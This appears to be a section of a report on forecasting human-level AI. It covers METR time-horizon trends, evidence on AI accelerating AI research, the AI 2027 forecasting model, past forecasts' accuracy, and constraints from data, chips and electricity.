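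In the November update, METR also tried to measure judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. On the design task, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects that establishing a trend for this kind of work will remain difficult, so progress on it cannot be extrapolated.

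Companies' records of their own work suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of slightly under three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The success rate varied a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts the 79% success rate on monitoring training runs with the 25% on writing code that serves models to users.

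*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) made a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of a model from OpenAI and one from Google to estimate the time horizons that METR's trend would imply for them. The estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times the one Google observed. These ratios are rough because they depend on an indirect conversion and on the two companies' different ways of recording tasks.

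If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag METR's tasks by five doublings, or only about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam found that the gap grew between June and October, and if it keeps growing, the same milestones could be delayed by many years. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled from 23% in March, which suggests the gap may not be growing. On the simple curve, that rise corresponds to a horizon doubling about every four and a half months, close to METR's pace. However, OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over and may have learned what their agents are good at, and seven months of such records is too little to establish a trend.

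Finally, the trend may not continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. It rejected a logistic curve, which grows fast and then levels off, because there was no sign of slowing. However, a logistic curve looks exponential early on, so the data could not rule out a later levelling-off. Some of the recent pace may also come from the switch to reinforcement learning, whose share of computing power cannot keep rising for ever. A return to a seven-month doubling time would fit this explanation.

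### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Progress could also speed up. If AI makes research on AI faster, better models arrive sooner and speed up research further. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. If each generation also takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, it arrives in 87% of the time, and progress accelerates. If each takes twice as much work, it needs a third more time than the last, and progress slows even though researchers are getting more help.

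OpenAI's figures show that agents do a growing share of its research tasks. Its median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some use as much as $23,000. These figures measure the help that researchers get, but not how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result. A researcher whose agent writes an experiment overnight may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

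In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

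Then, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed within weeks or he was using the term loosely. An index that the company tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, so the October report deserves more weight for now.

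The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

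- METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.
- The main measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing it gave between 1.1 and 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a part when it began in late 2025.

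Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on computing power for training as well as on better methods. Doubling the overall pace without a faster rise in computing power would therefore require better methods to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

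Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power stays the same, tripling output takes nine times as much labour, so the range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. Cotra raises the present figure to around 10, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. That is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

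The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Quadrupling labour alone would make progress 2.1 times as fast. If the company also tripled its research compute, progress would be 3.5 times as fast, and it would be wrong to attribute all of that to AI labour. If Tadepalli is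 right, the faster pace will last only while the company can keep expanding its supply of chips.

Even a large AI contribution would not prove that an explosion is coming. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence for the first link and therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before.

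The evidence on the link from labour to effort is weaker. A doubling of the pace refutes economists who thought a shortage of computing power would hold research back almost at once. A shortage could still do so later, when each researcher has so much AI labour that experiments become the main constraint. Davidson always thought a later shortage more plausible than an immediate one. He concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is superintelligent, is "far from inevitable".

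### The model behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast built on this feedback is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming by March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year.

The forecasting model has two stages. The first estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming of a company's best engineer faster and more cheaply. One method extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length such a coder would need. Another starts from the date when AI reaches the highest achievable score on a research engineering benchmark, then adds time for each ability it would still lack, such as working in a very large codebase.

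The first method gives much of the probability to curves on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. The rationale is that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few extra skills to manage a two-year project, so later doublings may be easier. But if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon by then.

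The starting point does not affect that date. A model that starts with a one-minute horizon reaches an infinite one in the same 40 months as a model that starts with a one-day horizon. The forum user titotal raised a similar, serious objection to the method in June 2025, arguing that the data did not justify such a curve and that it produced early dates almost regardless of the inputs. The doubling time has since fallen from seven months to 3.6, but a single change does not show that every future doubling will be shorter than the last.

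The second stage starts from the superhuman coder. The estimated time to each later milestone, up to superintelligence, is the time people would need to reach it without AI's help, divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. If people alone would need four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes about five months. This stage is why the scenario moves so fast, and it depends on the links that Davidson examines.

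Press reports have often confused Kokotajlo's dates, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction. When AI 2027 appeared, its team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028. By November 2025 his median had moved to about 2030. A new model, released at the end of that year, also gave later dates than the original, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate programming.

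The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. In April 2026, after three months of faster progress than the forecasters had expected, he moved it to mid-2028. These dates are not directly comparable with his earlier dates for AGI, because an automated coder could exist well before AI that can do everything else.

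AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted a superhuman coder 23 months after publication. In February 2026 its authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The quantities they had forecast had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the other predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman coder would take about 35 months and arrive in the spring of 2028.

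That comparison predates most of the progress of 2026, and later ones disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, places the doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that at 80% success the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its research and 114 times as long as Google's. Both could be right, since a company can improve its models quickly while they still fail at long, messy projects. But in the scenario, the faster research comes from agents that can handle such projects, so Naam's figures are evidence against its later stages even if Mowshowitz is right about the speed.

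### Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, used to be fairly cautious in his forecasts. On the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and in 2025 he argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

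The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the 2030 forecast. It supports expecting faster progress in the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as deriving a better training method or finding an error in a proof. But an AI researcher also has to decide which experiments should get scarce computing power, and may learn only weeks later whether the choice was good. Reaching "every field" would further require lasting memory and physical work, where AI has improved much less than in mathematics. The forecast therefore depends on automated researchers closing those gaps within about two years.

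Ege Erdil, a researcher and co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, four years after this report's cutoff for "near-term".

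Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates differ partly because they are forecasting different events. Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and full automation in 2040. But they also disagree about what happens after AI takes over programming.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree partly about how far research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. In *AI 2027*, huge numbers of automated researchers get much more out of each experiment, so progress accelerates even though computing power grows more slowly. Erdil has argued since 2025 that experiments themselves limit progress, in which case ten times as many ideas would mostly mean a longer queue for the same machines. METR's report supports Kokotajlo's view up to the first doubling of the pace of progress. Erdil could still be right after that, given Davidson's point about later shortages.

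They also disagree about how much an AI that excels at research could do for the rest of the economy. In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence soon designs robots and directs their production. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which involved more horsepower but also changes in agriculture, transport, law and finance, and the movement of people into cities. On this view, very capable AI would be one of many things that have to develop together, and more AI thinking could not replace the others.

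The comparison is stronger as an argument about economic growth than about when HLMI will first exist, because HLMI doesn't require new laws or cities. Physical work is still part of HLMI, though, and machines are slow to get practice at it. Kokotajlo's argument depends on AI speeding up this practice, while Erdil's depends on it staying slow even when AI does the research.

The next few years should provide evidence on both points. If a company's models kept improving faster during a year when its research computing power grew no faster than before, that would support Kokotajlo's view of research. If time horizons on checkable tasks passed a working month while agents inside the same company still struggled with jobs that take a person a day, Erdil's longer timeline would look more likely.

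## How earlier forecasts turned out

It will take years to find out whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right. But people have been publishing predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. More recently, forecasters have given probabilities for nearer events, such as a benchmark score at the end of the year, and several groups have scored those forecasts for accuracy.

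### The optimists of the 1960s

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that by about 1980 machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Many people date the remark to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his earlier guess.

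People who distrust today's forecasts often cite these failures. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources to see how typical the failures were. One famous quotation, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, may be false. The article reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying so, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

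Simon expected people to keep some rough manual work, some problem solving and jobs that involve dealing with others face to face, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. He still expected machines to be technically capable of all these jobs by about 1980, and he was wrong. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, since he left some jobs to people, but Simon was explaining which jobs people would keep for economic reasons.

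Other experts were more cautious at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suspected in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single part has an easily described job. He thought such a computer might be very hard to invent. His description fits a neural network fairly well. At the same meeting John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered Minsky's confident bets by asking "how long do we have to wait?"

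In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. By 2022 the first two groups had proved too optimistic, but the largest group had not.

After about 1973, most researchers avoided the subject of human-level AI. People who later collected AI forecasts found only three individual predictions of it published between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules within one narrow field. Researchers were most over-optimistic from about 1956 to 1973, and Muehlhauser's history therefore doesn't support the common belief that they have promised human-level machines continuously for seventy years.

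### "Always twenty years away"

People often say that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this saying against published predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range of years and the median of a set of expert opinions.

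Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also tested a theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. The theory failed, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

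The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained. The data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one that showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. As a result, five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

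| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups seem to differ. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, as one would expect if optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that asking a group selected for optimism brings the median date forward by around two decades. Relying on published statements instead of surveys brings it forward by less than a decade, because people are more likely to announce a date that is close.

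The cluster at around twenty years remains after the correction, but it need not come from bias. Suppose the crucial breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year. The chance that it happens within 20 years is then about 50%, and if a decade passes without it, the chance for the next 20 years is still the same. A forecaster who believed this could honestly answer "twenty years" every time.

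The collection is also a poor sample of the field. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in an edited version came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or from interviews by one blogger in 2011 and 2012.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters made the opposite mistake in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The institute put 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technology to 169 superforecasters and specialists, and could later grade 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

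| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. They were not independent, because better language models raised every score. Both groups underrated language models, and that one large error affected all four forecasts.

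The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So general caution about new technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

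Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to how much risk they saw for humanity by 2100, so a good three-year record is little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to believe. The tournament's question on AGI stays open until 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

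In October 2026 Todd graded forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Revenue in this table is annualised, which means that it is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (the median expert on the LEAP panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Software tasks completed with 80% success | About 3 hours long by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
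| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd expected more progress than most people did, but still forecast only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He explains that AI had started improving faster in 2024 and nobody could tell in early 2025 whether that would last, so he chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one.

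LEAP's experts expected time horizons to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR had already measured one of Anthropic's models at close to that, 3 hours and 6 minutes, on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

Todd chose which forecasts to grade, and several concern mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts were more accurate in a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The forecasters were a little too high on programming tasks (88% against 80.9%) and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark.

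Half of these people expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so the group was unusually enthusiastic. But that half did no better on the year's questions than those who expected it later. This is further evidence that one year's accuracy is not enough to tell who is right about human-level AI.

Forecasters were furthest off about AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. In the ESPAI survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. LEAP's experts had given a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040, as Murphy and colleagues report. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict it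 in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The researchers' forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late, which suggests that their date for human-level AI may also be too late. It doesn't follow that this date is off by the same 28 years, because mathematics suits current training methods much better than physical work does.

### Optimists who were wrong

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

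The Ledger, an anonymous website that uses language models to check its verdicts, counts three predictions by company leaders as misses. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only one came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on AI winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The site picks the most attention-getting predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often optimists are right.

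Some of these predictions were wrong mainly about timing. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by July 2026. Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. That rule fits Amodei's prediction fairly well, at least inside AI companies, but it doesn't fit Musk's, because nobody has shown a model that is smarter than every human at everything.

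### From gloom to excitement in two months

Expert opinion can change much faster than AI does. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, researched a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened during 2025. By the time it came out, the mood had reversed, mainly because of Claude Opus 4.5, a model that could finish sizeable programming projects alone. As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had made no progress on the obstacles people had cited that autumn, such as continual learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about the same pace throughout, so it is worth checking whether measured progress has also changed before treating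 a swing in expert opinion as news about AI.

Extending a measured trend can fail too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing at a rate that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. Wiblin calculated that if growth continued at that rate from $47 billion in May, the company's revenue would equal world economic output by early 2028. The same trend implied about $200 billion by September, but Todd puts the actual figure at around $65 billion.

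### Why the subject is hard to forecast

Forecasters often have different events in mind when they predict human-level AI. AI Impacts gives an example from interviews in 2011 and 2012. Pei Wang took a machine "roughly as good as humans" to mean one that processes information on the same principles as people do. Nils Nilsson, asked the same question, preferred to predict when machines could do about 80% of human jobs. If both had given only a year, their answers would have looked comparable. "Predict" is also ambiguous, since one person may name the year when AI becomes more likely than not and another the year when it is almost certain.

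Forecasters also have few past cases to learn from, because nobody has built human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes only money and hard work, which people estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. They give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a result that nobody could date, and note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved. The date of human-level AI is just as hard to estimate if lasting memory or physical skill needs a new idea, but extrapolation should work better if more computing power and training are enough.

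Benchmark scores add a problem of their own, because they tend to follow an S-curve: they stay low for a long time, shoot up and then level off near the maximum. Suppose a model gets 2% of a benchmark's questions right, and the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double every three months. A forecaster who looks at the first six months and extends a straight line will be badly wrong:

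| Months | Actual score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 25% | 13% |
| 18 | 57% | 19% |
| 24 | 84% | 24% |
| 30 | 95% | 30% |

Progress in this example is steady when measured by the odds, which double every three months. Todd says he made a version of this mistake in early 2025, when he didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Knowing about the curve helps, but a small error in the rate can still change the forecast substantially. If the odds doubled every four months instead, the score after 18 months would be 32% rather than 57%.

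The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the survey of 421 people opened. OpenAI then announced o3, a model that scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, by the end of 2024 that score had already passed the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. The survey's final median of 40% was therefore accurate partly because some people answered after seeing o3's result.

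In late 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three of the same 15. With so few problems, a modest improvement can raise the score a lot.

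AI forecasters also get feedback slowly. According to research that Armstrong and Sotala review, experts judge best when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but a researcher who in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 may have retired by the time anyone can check. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated its methods are. They add that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years, so forecasters have to keep starting again with new ones.

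Finally, many forecasters may benefit from what they predict. Saying AGI is near may help a company raise money, and saying it is far away may help a critic sell books. Organisations that warn about AI, including 80,000 Hours, get more attention if people expect it soon. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict. But when Todd graded forecasts, he found company leaders closer to the truth than superforecasters, who had much less at stake. A forecaster's stake in the answer is a good reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show in which direction the forecast is wrong.

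### Test scores and effects on the world

Predicting a model's scores and predicting its effects on the world are different skills. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, AI agents, and how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. But he also expected a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological versions, and neither happened. *AI 2027* has a similar record. Its technical predictions have come true somewhat late, at about 75% of the forecast pace, according to a July update to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Its prediction that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026 was wrong.

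Forecasts of AI's effects were too low in some cases and too high in others. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right.

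AI companies can earn high revenue while having only a small effect on the economy. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Revenue can also grow as soon as customers are willing to pay, while replacing a profession depends on employers, regulators and the public. For example, The Ledger graded Hinton's prediction by counting radiologists, but that count doesn't establish how well deep learning reads scans, because demand for scans can rise and radiologists also do other work.

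Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are more relevant to human-level AI than forecasts about jobs. Since 2022, most of the graded forecasts of ability have been too low, which is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that human-level AI is decades away. But those forecasts are about work done on a computer. The best-known forecasts about physical work, such as Tesla's claims about fully autonomous driving, have been too early.

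## What could slow or stop progress

Most forecasts of human-level AI assume that companies will keep getting more data, chips, electricity and money, and that nobody will make them stop. A shortage of any of these resources could slow research, and companies or governments could also slow it on purpose.

### Training data

Extra computing power helps less once developers run out of new text. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens can't get its loss below about 1.85, however large it is. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of usable human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032.

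Developers have several ways around a shortage of text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text. Models can also write training text for other models, and reinforcement learning can generate new training data wherever a program can check the answers. The AI100 panel counts data among the limits scaling is now reaching, but OpenAI's text prediction improved faster in 2026 than in previous years, so a shortage of text has not stopped the company yet. A lack of data is more likely to slow progress on skills that people seldom write down or record, such as repairing a roof.

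### Chips and memory

With more chips, a company can train larger models and try more ideas. Supply is slow to follow demand because a new chip factory takes years to build. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply at once.

Memory chips are already scarce. Supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. So far, phone and computer buyers have borne much of the shortage because AI companies can outbid them. But if supply agreements and AI orders doubled, they would take up all of the current capacity, and AI could then grow only as fast as manufacturers added more.

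Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2023 rate was unusually high because companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect buyers moving from one generation of chips to the next.

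Suppose that progress depended only on the logarithm of computing power, so that every sixfold increase brought the same improvement. At the 2023 rate, one such step took a year. At 2.5-fold a year it takes ln 6 ÷ ln 2.5, or 1.79 ÷ 0.92, which is about two years. The table gives the same calculation for other rates:

| How computing power grows | Time for a sixfold increase |
|---|---|
| Sixfold a year (chip sales in 2023) | 1 year |
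| 3.3-fold a year (the largest single data centre since August 2024) | 1.5 years |
| 2.5-fold a year (chip sales since 2024) | 2 years |
| 1.5-fold a year (a hypothetical shortage) | 4.4 years |
| The same amount sold every year | More than 8 years |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's finding that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months. Capacity at a single site matters for the largest training runs, which need many chips in one place.

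The last row shows what would happen if sales of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stopped growing. The past year's sales would make up about 60% of all the computing power sold so far. Each further year would add the same amount, so the total would take more than eight years to reach six times its present size. Research would slow a great deal, even with companies buying as many chips each year as before.

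### Why measured progress has not slowed

By this arithmetic, AI should have improved about half as fast since 2024 as it did in 2023. Instead, progress on broad measures of ability has sped up, and METR's time horizons now double in about half the time they used to. So the speed of progress can't depend only on computing power.

Better methods are the most important of the other factors. Suppose that in 2023 they tripled what a company could get from a given chip each year. That gain and sixfold growth in chips would together have increased effective computing power 18-fold. With chips growing only 2.5-fold, methods would have to contribute 7.2-fold a year to keep the same pace. That is a large gain, but developers adopted large-scale reinforcement learning during these years. If methods now improve twice as fast as before, as Cotra's estimate for Anthropic suggests, two years of threefold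 gains would come in one. The yearly gain would then be ninefold, more than the 7.2-fold needed.

Letting models reason longer when they are used has also helped, and the capacity to do this has grown quickly. Epoch AI found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than its raw computing power, largely because of newer chips.

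Some of these gains can't be repeated for long. A company that raises the share of its chips used for research from 20% to 40% doubles the computing power its researchers have. It can double that share once more, to 80%, but then has few chips left to shift. Slower growth in chips may therefore not noticeably slow progress in the models until companies have run out of chips to shift, and even then, methods might improve fast enough to make up for it.

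### Electricity and sites

AI chips need data centers and electricity to run. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Korolov (2026) reported in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power shortages and local moratoriums were delaying data center projects in many places by August 2026.

On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a billion-dollar Meta project (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

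Local votes against data centers have so far had little effect on total capacity. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. If one county turns a developer away, the developer can usually try another.

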